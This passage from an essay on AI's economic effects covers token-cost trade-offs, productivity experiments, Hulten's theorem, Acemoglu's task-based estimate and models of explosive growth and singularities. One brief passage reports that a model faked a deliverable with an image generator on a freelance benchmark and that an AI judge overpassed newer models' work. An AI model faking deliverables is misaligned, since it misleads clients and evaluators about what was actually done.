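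Developers can trade computing used for training against computing used for running a model only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. Epoch AI shows that this range is enough for increasing returns if a developer raises both together and keeps their ratio within bounds. The increasing returns must eventually end, because producing a token takes some minimum amount of arithmetic, and beyond some point more training no longer improves performance on a given task. The formula therefore supports a number of doublings with increasing returns, but Epoch AI does not say how many.

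### How better models changed people's work

The formula describes AI working alone. Two controlled experiments by Yale economist Ali Merali instead measured how better models affect the people who use them.

Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, recruited 300 professionals who translate from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without AI and then five more, either with one of 13 language models or, in a control group, again without AI. Experienced translators graded the results, and high grades earned a bonus. Each text took about ten minutes to translate without AI.

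Translators who had any of the models took 31% less time than the control group. Among those who had a model, each tenfold increase in its training computing cut the time by 12.3%, and raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations and earnings per minute by 16.1%. Each tenfold increase cut the time by 21.1% for slower translators and 4.9% for faster ones. The models' training computing spanned only a little over two orders of magnitude, so the result gives little guidance about models a million times larger. Merali paid less than a dollar in total for the AI used in nearly 1,400 assisted translations.

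*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), a later study, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. It again randomly assigned each participant to one of 13 models or to no AI. Access to a model raised basic earnings per minute by 81%. Time per task fell by about 8% for each year later that a model was released.

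A tenfold increase in training computing cut the time by about 6%, but with so few models Merali could not distinguish that effect from zero (p ≈ 0.31). The study's estimate that computing accounts for 56% of the yearly gain is therefore weak. Assistance added $1.58 a minute to total earnings on analytical tasks, but only $0.34 on multi-step tasks that needed outside tools. Merali gave participants a text chatbot with few tools, so current agents might do better on the multi-step tasks.

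Both effects are much smaller than the Epoch AI formula implies. If c is 1, doubling the training computing doubles what a model can do with the same chips. In Merali's data, doubling it makes an assisted translator about 4% faster and an assisted consultant about 2% faster. The reason may be that people didn't benefit from the better answers of stronger models. In the second study, when the models worked alone, their grades rose by about half a point out of seven for each tenfold increase in computing, and the best models scored above 6. People working alone averaged 3.5. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, so they improved the weak models' answers and made the strong models' answers worse.

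Merali estimated from these results that AI would raise US productivity over ten years by about 7% using the translators' data and about 20% using the professionals'. The 20% is the product of the share of tasks that AI can affect, labour's share of their cost, and a projected 175% gain in output per hour. But in the framework, the last factor should be the saving in cost, and someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for the same work. Using 64% lowers the estimate from 20% to about 7%.

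### Quality, checking and demand

Both conversions assume that the AI's work is as good as the person's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, where human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from a best score of 2.5% less than eight months earlier. The gap is wider on longer work. Fable 5 also led a test of multi-week office projects, meeting every requirement on 3% of them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

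Meta's token use offers a rough check on the exchange rate. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's 85,000 employees each used about 1 million output tokens a day. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour, that equals one to ten extra hours of skilled work per employee per day, as if the workforce were between an eighth larger and more than twice as large. It seems more likely that many of those tokens produced far less work than the exchange rate implies.

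Checking an AI agent's work can cost more than producing it. Suppose an agent attempts a one-hour task for $6, with a random 50% chance of success on each attempt, and an engineer on $75 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each one. Each attempt then costs about $25, and a usable result costs about $50 on average. Even if tokens were free, a usable result would still cost $37.50, half of what the engineer would be paid to do the task.

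Developers would like AI to do the checking too. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models, but the judge passed two to three times as many projects from newer models as human judges did. For example, GPT-5.5 faked a bathroom picture with an image generator, and a judge could catch this only by opening and inspecting the 3D model.

Removing people from a task can also be expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) examines 420 work tasks that involve interpreting images, using a survey of 3,778 experts to find how accurate the work must be. Going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than reaching good accuracy, so firms often do best to automate only part of a task. For single firms, automation was cost-effective for about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks. The share rose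 sharply when all firms could use one system and split its development cost, so the "train once, deploy many" advantage also affects how work is divided between people and machines.

An AI worker in the table also differs from a person in the work it can do. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on freelance projects did not fall as the projects took people longer. Agents took minutes to finish some work that takes a person hours, such as digital art, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The 65 million workers in the table therefore represent hours of work on the tasks AI can do, and they could not fill 65 million jobs.

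The conversions don't measure demand for the extra work, but at today's prices demand looks strong. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices the company charges customers, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Over an eight-hour day, $600 comes to $75 an hour, about what a second engineer would cost. Software engineers worldwide could also use a large part of current capacity. Epoch AI calculates that if those who use AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or staff at Meta, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

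But the fourfold gain from doubling computing assumes that prices stay fixed while output quadruples. Spending on AI work would still rise if lower prices increased purchases enough. If buyers buy only 0.5% more for each 1% fall in price, however, selling four times as much means cutting the price to a sixteenth, and spending falls to a quarter of what it was.

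## How much does a falling token price add to GDP?

Cheaper tokens raise GDP just as cheaper steel or electricity does, by leaving people and firms with more money and labour for other things. The gain depends on how much they were already spending on AI. Economists calculate it with Hulten's theorem. When the cost of one input falls slightly, total factor productivity rises by that input's cost share times the proportional cost saving. If AI services take 1% of all spending and their price falls by 10%, the gain is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. The theorem assumes markets are competitive enough that spending on an input roughly reflects its value.

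The effect of a large price fall has to be added up over many small steps, because AI's share of spending can change along the way. If that share stayed at 1%, each tenfold fall in AI's price would add 0.01 × ln 10, or about 2.3%, to output. Each further fall adds less if the share shrinks as the price drops, and more if it grows. Extrapolating from token prices to GDP therefore requires a forecast of AI's share of spending.

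### AI's share of spending

The price of AI output at a fixed quality has already fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Suppose it falls by that much again, tenfold a year for three years, and AI services start at 1% of spending. If everything else stays fixed, the outcome depends only on σ, the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else. Once the price has fallen to a fraction p of its starting level,

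AI's share = 0.01 × p^(1−σ) / (0.01 × p^(1−σ) + 0.99)

The table gives the share at the end of each year, with the growth that AI added during the year in brackets.

| Year | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32% (1.4%) | 1% (2.3%) | 3.1% (4.4%) |
| 2 | 0.10% (0.4%) | 1% (2.3%) | 9.2% (13.8%) |
| 3 | 0.03% (0.1%) | 1% (2.3%) | 24% (43.6%) |
| Total gain | 2.0% | 7.2% | 71% |

When σ is 0.5, making AI a thousand times cheaper leaves the economy 2% larger, and making it free would add less than a tenth of a percentage point more. When σ is 1, AI adds 2.3% to GDP annually as long as its price keeps falling tenfold a year, which would roughly double US growth but not make it accelerate. Of the three cases, growth speeds up from year to year only when σ is 1.5, and it passes the 30% threshold in the third year.

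Extrapolating to explosive growth requires σ above 1, or some other reason for AI's share of spending to rise, such as AI taking over work that people do now. If prices fell tenfold a year, AI would add 30% growth by itself once it took about 11% of all spending. If prices fell fivefold a year, it would need about 16%.

Recent spending appears to fit the favourable case. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a Bank of Canada staff paper, estimates that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while the quality-adjusted output of AI grew by more than 2,000% a year. This means the price fell to about a ninth of its previous level each year, since spending grew 2.4-fold and output 21-fold. If the price fall alone had caused the extra buying, σ would be about 1.4.

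But spending also rose because models learned to do work that no earlier model could do at any price, and because new customers arrived. The estimate also includes research and training, which companies pay for in the hope of later sales. In an earlier version of the market study, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured customers' response to price more directly, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure service. They found short-run elasticities just above one and concluded that lower prices have limited scope to raise total spending. If σ were 1.1, a thousandfold price fall would raise AI's share from 1% to only about 2% and add about 10% to output over the three years. The long-run response could be stronger, since a firm may need years to rebuild its work around cheap AI, but nobody has yet been able to measure it.

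In a talk on the same research, Fradkin (2025) reported that customers moved to better models as the price at fixed quality fell, so the average price they paid per token stayed fairly flat. Someone who pays full price for the new model when last year's is available for a tenth as much presumably values the improvement at more than the saving. The fixed-quality price is therefore a reasonable guide to what existing customers gained, even though their bills did not fall.

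### The precedent of computers

Forecasters have extrapolated from computing to the economy before. In the 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that information technology was improving at a "double exponential" rate, meaning that the growth rate itself rises, and that competition would carry the gains into every industry. US labour productivity growth seemed to support this. It was 1.6% a year until 1994 and 2.4% after that, and it reached 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. Kurzweil expected the economy's underlying growth rate to "continue to double approximately every decade". Starting from 3.5%, which Kurzweil said policymakers considered the safe limit, that would have meant 7% growth in 2011, 14% in 2021 and 28% in 2031.

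The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) checks the forecast against US growth from 2002 to 2024. Growth passed 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil acknowledged in a 2024 book that productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and called this a puzzle.

Hulten's theorem helps to explain why economic growth stayed near 2% despite the 100-million-fold gain in desktop computing that Jones emphasises. That gain works out to about 45% a year over 50 years. At that pace, computers would have had to account for about 70% of all spending to produce 30% growth by themselves.

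Their actual share was much smaller. Information technology's share of US value added (the value that producers add to the materials they buy) peaked in 2000 at just under 4.5% and has since fallen to about 3%, according to slides by Jones described in survival8's *AI And Our Economic Future* (2026), a write-up of the talk. In a 2025 talk, Jones gave a lower series with the same shape, which rose from 2.5% to 3.1% during the 1990s and then fell to about 2%. Computers spread widely, but their price fell faster than their quantity grew.

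No single value of σ fits this history. The share's rise in the 1990s is consistent with a σ above 1, and its later fall with a σ below 1. New uses such as the internet and the investment boom of the late 1990s probably explain part of the rise. Someone who estimated σ in 1999 would have forecast a growing share for computers just before it began to shrink, which is a reason for caution about the 2024 and 2025 figures for AI.

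A product with a small share of spending can still add a lot to growth when its price falls this fast. At 3% of spending and a gain of 45% a year, computers would have contributed about 1.1 percentage points to annual growth, more than half of the usual 2%. The true contribution was probably smaller, since information technology includes services that did not get cheaper nearly as fast as transistors. But the calculation is consistent with Jones's suggestion that great inventions may have kept growth from slowing down.

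The computer boom temporarily raised productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put US labour productivity growth at 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995, 2.2% from 1996 to 2007 and 1% from 2008 to 2017. Kurzweil wrote roughly midway through this wave and took it for the start of a permanent acceleration.

AI could still turn out differently. Its price at fixed quality has been falling much faster than 45% a year, so it needs a much smaller share to have the same effect. It might also take over tasks that computers never reached.

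### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

Forecasters can also start from the tasks people do at work. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) applies Hulten's theorem to tasks and calculates the productivity gain as the share of GDP in tasks that AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. Aghion and Bunel write this calculation as a product of four numbers and replace three of them with their own. The last column of the table is a hypothetical in which AI is useful and profitable for every task in the economy.

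| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Aghion and Bunel, highest values | Every task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks that AI could help with | 19.9% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| Part of those tasks where AI is worth its cost | 23% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% | 22.8% |
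| Percentage points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 | 2.28 |

Acemoglu's numbers come from early studies. The 19.9% is an estimate of the share of tasks that language models could speed up considerably. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found AI worth its cost in less than a quarter of the vision tasks it could do. The 27% is the average of two experiments, in which AI raised productivity by 14% for customer-service staff and 40% for professional writing.

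Aghion and Bunel reply that all three figures are too low. They prefer a study based on the abilities each job requires, which finds that about 60% of work in rich countries is exposed to AI. They also cite an experiment in which programmers' productivity rose by 56%. Finally, they object that the 23% assumes AI will get no cheaper for ten years. The study behind that figure projects that it would rise to about 50% within a decade if computing costs fell 22% a year, and to about 80% if they halved every year.

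The falling price of AI enters the calculation only through that second row. The value in that row cannot exceed 100%, so however fast prices fall, they can at most double Aghion and Bunel's main estimate, to about 1.4 points a year. Forecasters can therefore agree on token prices and still disagree widely about GDP.

Lower prices could also raise the saving on each task, but this effect has a limit too. Jones and Tonetti show that the switch from people to machines itself produces no productivity growth, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine gets cheaper. If an hour of work costs $75 when a person does it and $7.50 when AI does it, the saving is 90%. Another tenfold price fall raises it to 99%, and the next one to 99.9%. Where people still have to check the work, the limit is lower. In the earlier example of an engineer checking an agent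 that fails half the time, even free tokens would save only half the cost.

The dispute over which tasks AI can learn concerns the first row. Acemoglu expects AI only to imitate average human behaviour on tasks where success is hard to judge, such as making a diagnosis or a hiring decision. As AI takes over easier tasks, workers move into these hard ones, where AI contributes little. Health care alone is about 18% of US GDP, according to AI Frontiers.

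Korinek expects AI to take on the hard tasks as models improve, and AI Frontiers proposes using wages to test this view against Acemoglu's. If copywriters' wages fall while those of nurses and teachers hold steady, Acemoglu is right to separate easy tasks from hard ones. If pay gaps between occupations narrow faster than retraining could explain, AI is starting to do the hard tasks too.

But even if Korinek were entirely right on this point, the formula would not produce explosive growth. In the last column of the table, AI helps with every task in the economy and adds 2.3 points a year, about as much as total growth today. The formula counts savings on work that people already do, whereas explosive growth requires AI systems to do enormous amounts of additional work, including building more machines and inventing better ones. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum,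 mainly objects that Acemoglu's paper draws a conclusion about AI's whole economic effect after leaving out the most important channels, above all research. Aghion and Bunel say their own estimate may be a lower bound for the same reason, though they also warn that a few dominant technology companies could hold the gains back.

Two more estimates are far below the 30% line. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (Cunningham, 2025) lists an estimate of 2.5% from economists at the Bank for International Settlements. Aghion and Bunel compare AI with earlier technologies and estimate that it would add 0.8 percentage points to growth if it matches the computer boom in the United States, and 1.3 if it matches electrification in Europe. They expect the extra growth to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

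### What GDP misses when AI is nearly free

Some of AI's benefits may never appear in GDP. Suppose a household pays an accountant $300 to prepare its tax return. The next year, an AI service prepares an equally good return for $3, and the household spends the other $297 in restaurants. If statisticians treat the two returns as the same service, they value both at last year's price of $300, and real GDP rises by the $297 spent on meals. If they classify the AI service as a new software product, they record $300 less accounting, $3 more software and $297 more meals. Real GDP then does not change, although the household gains just as much.

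Statisticians cannot count tax returns and meals in a common unit, so they calculate real GDP growth by combining the growth of each product, weighted by what people spend on it. As Philip Trammell put it on Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* podcast, "real GDP is not a quantity". A free product gets no weight, however much people use it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) cites Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that national accounts may understate AI's contribution when the gains come as better quality, saved time or output that markets price poorly.

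Kurzweil uses this argument to explain the missing growth. The 2001 essay held that official statistics understated improvements in quality by at least a percentage point a year. The 2024 book says that a smartphone adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP, while the far weaker computer that MIT bought in 1963 added $3.1 million. It also values the time Americans spend on social media at what they could have earned, and so estimates a benefit of more than $1 trillion a year, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue.

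That method probably overstates the benefit, since people would otherwise have enjoyed some other pastime, and the Foundation for American Innovation doubts that academic economists take it seriously. The $1 trillion is also too small to make Kurzweil's forecast correct. It was about 5% of US GDP in 2020, so if all of it had appeared since 2005, it would have added about 0.3 points to annual growth, while his forecast required more than ten extra points by 2021.

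The unmeasured benefits of AI could be much larger. Better medical research might give people many more years of healthy life, and Conversable Economist suggests that such gains could matter more than faster growth. But they would not help a government counting on AI to pay its debts, because it can tax only what people earn and spend. Very good free entertainment could even reduce GDP by drawing people away from paid work. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* cites research by Mark Aguiar and colleagues, who found that better video games and recreational computing led young men to work fewer hours.

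## When does growth become explosive rather than merely faster?

Growth models include two effects that estimates based on Hulten's theorem leave out: firms spend extra output on more machines, and machines take over research. Economists who use these models often call any growth that keeps accelerating "explosive", whatever its rate, so a modeled economy can "explode" and still take a century to exceed 30% annual growth.

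### Capital with a fixed workforce

A standard way to describe an economy is

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponents are the shares of US income that go to capital and labour. If the workforce and technology stay fixed, doubling the number of machines multiplies output by 2^0.4, a 32% increase. The next doubling adds another 32% but takes twice as many new machines. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

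Machines also wear out. If a country invests a share s of its output and loses a share δ of its capital each year, its capital grows at the rate

s × (Y/K) − δ

Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* puts the US capital stock at $70 trillion, so the country produces a little over 40 cents of output a year for each dollar of capital. If 20% of output is invested (s) and 5% of capital wears out each year (δ), capital grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%, in the first year. Output grows more slowly than capital, so the ratio of output to capital falls. Once it reaches 0.25, investment only replaces what wears out and growth stops. By then capital has grown 2.2-fold and output only 37%. Further growth has to come from more workers or better technology.

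### Machines that replace all labour

Suppose machines can do every job that people do. Twice as many machines then means twice as many workers as well, and output doubles. Output becomes proportional to capital, Y = A × K, where A is now the output from each unit of capital. That ratio does not fall as machines accumulate, so the economy grows every year at

sA − δ

without any new ideas. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of such models, interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

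| Output per unit of capital (A) | Time for a machine to produce its own cost | Growth if s = 20% | Growth if s = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 3% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 year | 15% | 35% |
| 1.75 | 7 months | 30% | 65% |
| 2 | 6 months | 35% | 75% |

At today's ratio of capital to output, a fully automated economy that invests 20% of its output grows by 3% a year, about as fast as the world economy does now. Full automation is therefore not enough for explosive growth. At that rate of investment, the machines must also produce enough to repay their cost within about seven months.

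Today's ratio is only a reference point, because people helped to produce the output it measures. In an automated economy, the ratio would depend on the cost of building a replacement for a worker. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, investment buys both ordinary capital and AI workers as productive as the average American, and growth passes 30% if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate. At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is $15,000. They estimate that the actual cost is also $15,000, assuming an AI worker needs as much computing as a human brain, roughly 10^15 operations a second.

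That estimate looks too low given their own hardware figures. They price an H100 chip with three years of electricity at $60,000, and at the 40% utilisation they assume, the chip could run 1.6 such workers. Each worker would then cost $37,500, which would require a saving rate of about 38%. But three years of the 49% annual gain in computing per dollar would cut that cost to about $11,000. The brain estimate is a bigger uncertainty, since a figure ten times higher is also plausible and would make explosive growth unlikely at the prices they used. They also leave out robot bodies, which a worker needs for physical jobs.

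### Growth that speeds up

If technology, A, keeps improving after machines have taken over production, the growth rate keeps rising. When A improves at a rate g, output grows at g + sA − δ. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, call this a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate increases without limit but is finite at every date.

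Such an explosion can be very slow. Starting from A = 0.4 with the same saving and wear as before, if technology improves by 1% a year, growth starts at 4% and passes 30% after about 145 years. If technology improves by 10% a year, growth starts at 13% and passes 30% after about 12 years.

In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is a singularity in the strict sense. This can happen when improvement in technology depends on the number of machines.

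### Adding the production of ideas

An idea production function describes how research turns into better technology. Trammell and Korinek use a common version:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve half the growth rate once technology is twice as advanced.

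Permanently doubling research effort speeds up progress at first. The speedup fades as ideas get harder to find, but technology stays ahead of where it would have been, eventually by a factor of 2^(λ/β). In 2020 Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues estimated λ/β at about one third for the US economy as a whole, which implies that doubling research effort would raise the level of technology by about 26% in the long run.

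With these numbers, two growing inputs produce increasing returns. If a fully automated economy builds a copy of every factory, machine and AI worker, output doubles without any new ideas, because both sets can use the same designs. The larger economy also does twice as much research, which eventually raises technology by 26% and brings output to about 2.5 times its original level. Each machine now produces 26% more, so the next doubling takes less time, and growth speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find.

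Growth can become explosive even if people still do part of the work. Let α be the exponent on capital in production, which is 0.4 today, and suppose that machines do all the research. Doubling the machines then multiplies output by 2^(α + 1/3) in the long run. At an α of 0.4 the factor is 1.66, so output falls behind capital and growth slows. At 0.8 the factor is 2.2, and growth accelerates. The threshold is an α of two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu get nearly the same threshold, 0.68, by using the unrounded estimate of the 1/3 term. If machines do only half of the research, the threshold rises to about 0.83.

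Aghion, Jones and Jones published a general proof that a singularity does not require full automation. Charles Jones later acknowledged that one step was wrong and credited Philip Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives a similar condition, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date once automation of goods and ideas together passes a threshold.

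The thresholds hold only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is exactly 1. Aghion, Jones and Jones find that when σ is below 1, a singularity requires machines to do every task, because any remaining human work would be what Jones and Tonetti call a weak link, limiting growth.

Automating research alone makes a weaker case for explosive growth. If production still needs people, output grows in proportion to technology, and the supply of machines grows with output. A doubling of technology then doubles the machines available for research, but if λ/β is one third, twice the research raises technology by only 26%, so each round of the feedback loop is smaller than the last. Trammell and Korinek show that the loop sustains itself only if λ is at least as large as β. At a ratio of one third, automated research raises long-run growth from a third of the population growth rate to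 half of it, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows 1% a year. They still expect a period of fast progress during the transition, as computers join the research workforce, and that progress could bring forward the automation of production. Estimates of λ/β for chips and software are much higher than one third, so the case for automated AI research is considered separately.

### The date of a singularity

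The simplest equation for growth that feeds on itself is

dX/dt = g × X^Φ

The size of the economy, X, starts at 1 and initially grows at the rate g. The growth rate at any moment is g × X^(Φ−1), where the exponent Φ sets the strength of the feedback. As the economy grows, this rate stays constant if Φ is 1, falls if Φ is smaller and rises if Φ is larger.

To find when X becomes infinite, divide both sides by X^Φ and integrate from the starting size of 1:

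(1 − X^(1−Φ)) / (Φ − 1) = g × t

If Φ is above 1, X^(1−Φ) shrinks to zero as X grows without limit. The singularity therefore arrives at

t = 1 / ((Φ − 1) × g)

Two economies that both start with 3% growth show how much Φ matters.

| | Φ = 1.5 | Φ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity | year 67 | year 333 |
| Growth reaches 30% | year 60 | year 300 |
| Size of the economy at that point | 100 times the start | 10 billion times the start |

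Both equations have a singularity, but only the one with Φ = 1.5 makes explosive growth plausible. With Φ = 1.1, the economy would have to become 10 billion times larger before growth reached 30%, and it would presumably run out of land, energy or materials first. Evidence that Φ is above 1 therefore supports explosive growth only if Φ is well above 1.

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that an equation that predicts infinite output need not be wrong, because many scientific theories hold only within limits. Davidson adds that the feedback could work for a long time before physical resources cap it.

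Growth can be explosive even when one resource is fixed. Trammell and Korinek model a fully automated economy in which land is fixed and earns a constant 5% of income. If technology improves at a steady rate, land stops growth from accelerating, but output still grows 20 times as fast as technology, or 20% a year if technology improves by 1% a year. This result depends on land's share staying at 5%. The share would rise if machines became plentiful and land turned out to be hard to replace.

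Incentives could hold growth back even where technology would allow it to accelerate. An inventor earns profits only until somebody makes a better version. Aghion, Jones and Jones model a research process with two stages, one sped up by machines and the other done by people. When each invention follows the last almost at once, the reward for the human stage falls towards zero, and people stop doing it. Research that needs no people, or that governments pay for, would avoid the problem.

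### What the two reviews conclude

Trammell and Korinek think automating production is the more dependable route to much faster growth. Under nearly all standard assumptions, they expect growth to rise dramatically once machines can replace people well enough to build more machines. They also argue that even if robots never got cheaper, rising wages would eventually make them worth buying. They don't assign probabilities to their scenarios.

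Besides increasing returns and cheap AI workers, Erdil and Besiroglu consider a one-off gain from automation. In one example, machines do 90% of tasks at almost no cost, σ is 0.5, and output ends up 100 times higher. Whether this counts as explosive depends on how long it takes, since a hundredfold rise averages 58% growth a year over 10 years, 26% over 20 and 9.6% over 50. The example also assumes almost unlimited AI work on the automated tasks, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computers could run at most about 100 million human-level workers.

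Erdil and Besiroglu then examine nine objections, including regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI systems and people's preference for human service. They judge each unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Even so, if each objection had a 10% chance of preventing it and all were independent, the chance that at least one would do so would be 61%. They think the true figure is lower because the objections tend to succeed or fail together. For instance, if large numbers of AI workers are good at solving problems in general, they will find ways around several bottlenecks at once.

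The paper's introduction puts the chance of both widespread automation and explosive growth at roughly even, but its conclusion gives those odds for explosive growth only on the condition that AI can do most or all work. The paper argues for the weaker, conditional claim. Under that claim, someone who doubts that such AI will arrive this century would put the chance of explosive growth well below one half.

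### Output and ideas before 1900

Some economists think the same feedback operated for most of history, through people rather than machines, which would strengthen the case for the models. In an influential 1993 paper, Michael Kremer assumed that more people have more ideas, that better technology produces more food, and that more food supports more people. Under these assumptions, labour grows with output, as a workforce of AI systems would.

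Kremer tested the link between population and ideas on five regions that rising seas had cut off from one another by about 10,000 BCE. From largest to smallest, they were Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. According to Davidson, regions that started with more people had more advanced technology in 1500 CE, without exception. The chance of that order arising at random is 1 in 120. But larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the cause.

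If population and ideas drove each other, growth should have accelerated throughout history. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) tests this with estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. Its model adds random shocks to the equation above, so an epidemic, for example, can delay progress for centuries. The best fit gives a Φ of about 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Most of the historical estimates fall near the middle of the range the model predicts for them.

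When Roodman's curve is extended into the future, the median year in which it reaches infinity is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 10^(−69). That probability is so low because the equation includes no limit on resources, so it is weak evidence about the real economy. Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that output could rise enormously or collapse.

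An earlier extrapolation of this kind has just failed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and found that it became infinite in November 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) finds that a curve with a singularity in 2030 fits population growth from about 1700 to 2000, but that population departs from the curve after that. Yakovenko predicts a peak of about 8.2 billion people around 2030 instead of a singularity.

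In a 2000 analysis that Roodman summarises, the economist Robin Hanson described two million years of output as a sum of exponential trends, each with its own doubling time. The trends became dominant in turn with toolmaking, farming and industry, and each was much faster than the last. Hanson projected the pattern forward and suggested that output in the next era might double within days. However, three eras provide only two transitions to learn from, and the calculation doesn't identify what would cause a third.

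### Poor data and 150 years of steady growth

Figures for world output as far back as 5000 BCE are rough reconstructions, but Davidson reports that the errors hardly affect the forecast. When Roodman moved the data points to the top or bottom of their uncertainty ranges, the median date of explosive growth changed by less than five years. This is because growth was clearly much slower in the distant past than it is now, whatever the exact figures.

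The errors matter much more for the explanation. The increasing-returns models imply that growth sped up gradually over thousands of years. Davidson thinks the true figures could be consistent with roughly constant growth from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE, followed by a single acceleration around the Industrial Revolution, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued. This reading gives much less reason to expect another acceleration, although anyone who accepts it still has to explain why the first one happened and why it could not happen again. Roodman's model still gave better than even odds of explosive growth by 2100 when Davidson fitted it to data starting in 1300, but not when he used data starting in 1600.

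Recent growth data are more reliable than older data, but they fit Roodman's curve less well. His model implies that the world economy should have been growing by about 7% a year in 2020, whereas the average over the previous two decades was about 3.5%. With Φ at 1.55, the singularity formula gives a date 26 years after 2020 if growth is 7%, close to Roodman's date, and 52 years after 2020 if growth is 3.5%. In Davidson's variant of the model, which starts from actual recent growth, the median year in which growth passes 30% is 2082 instead of 2043. The 80% range is 2035 to 2870, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

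The richest countries deviate even more from the model. US income per person kept growing at a steady 2% a year, while world output kept accelerating for longer as poorer countries caught up. When Roodman fitted the model to French income per person, every observation after 1870 fell below the median prediction.

Davidson attributes the steady growth since about 1880 to the end of the feedback from output to population. Around then, people in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output raised incomes rather than population. The models predict that growth should then stop accelerating, as it did. AI workers could restart the acceleration, because higher output would again pay for a larger workforce.

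This reply defends the mechanism but not the predicted dates. If the feedback stopped around 1880, a curve fitted across that break cannot be used to predict when explosive growth will come, so neither 2047 nor 2082 is a valid forecast. The timing then depends on when AI can replace most human labour, which cannot be inferred from past output.

Another possible explanation is that research became harder in the 20th century, so that more workers would help less than they once did. Davidson considers this possible but less likely, since several growth models predict that acceleration would have continued if population had kept rising with output, even as research became harder. Roodman finds it puzzling that US income per person kept growing steadily while population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Supporters of the population account reply that the number of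 researchers kept growing much faster than the population, which cannot go on indefinitely. Without AI, they expect growth to slow this century.

New bottlenecks could also appear. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has become about 30 times faster since the early agricultural era and has met one lasting obstacle, when higher output stopped leading to population growth. Applying a simple statistical rule to that record gives a 40% chance of another obstacle before growth speeds up another tenfold. They think this estimate is too high, because land and energy are still far from exhausted.

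Annual growth of 30% would be far outside anything on record. Even China, while adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, did not sustain more than about 10%. Davidson replies that world growth was about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in the 20th century, so a forecaster in either of the earlier periods who ruled out a tenfold increase because it was unprecedented would eventually have been wrong. Past increases show that such a change is possible, but the one from 0.3% to 3% took more than 150 years, and explosive growth by 2100 would require another tenfold increase in about half that time.

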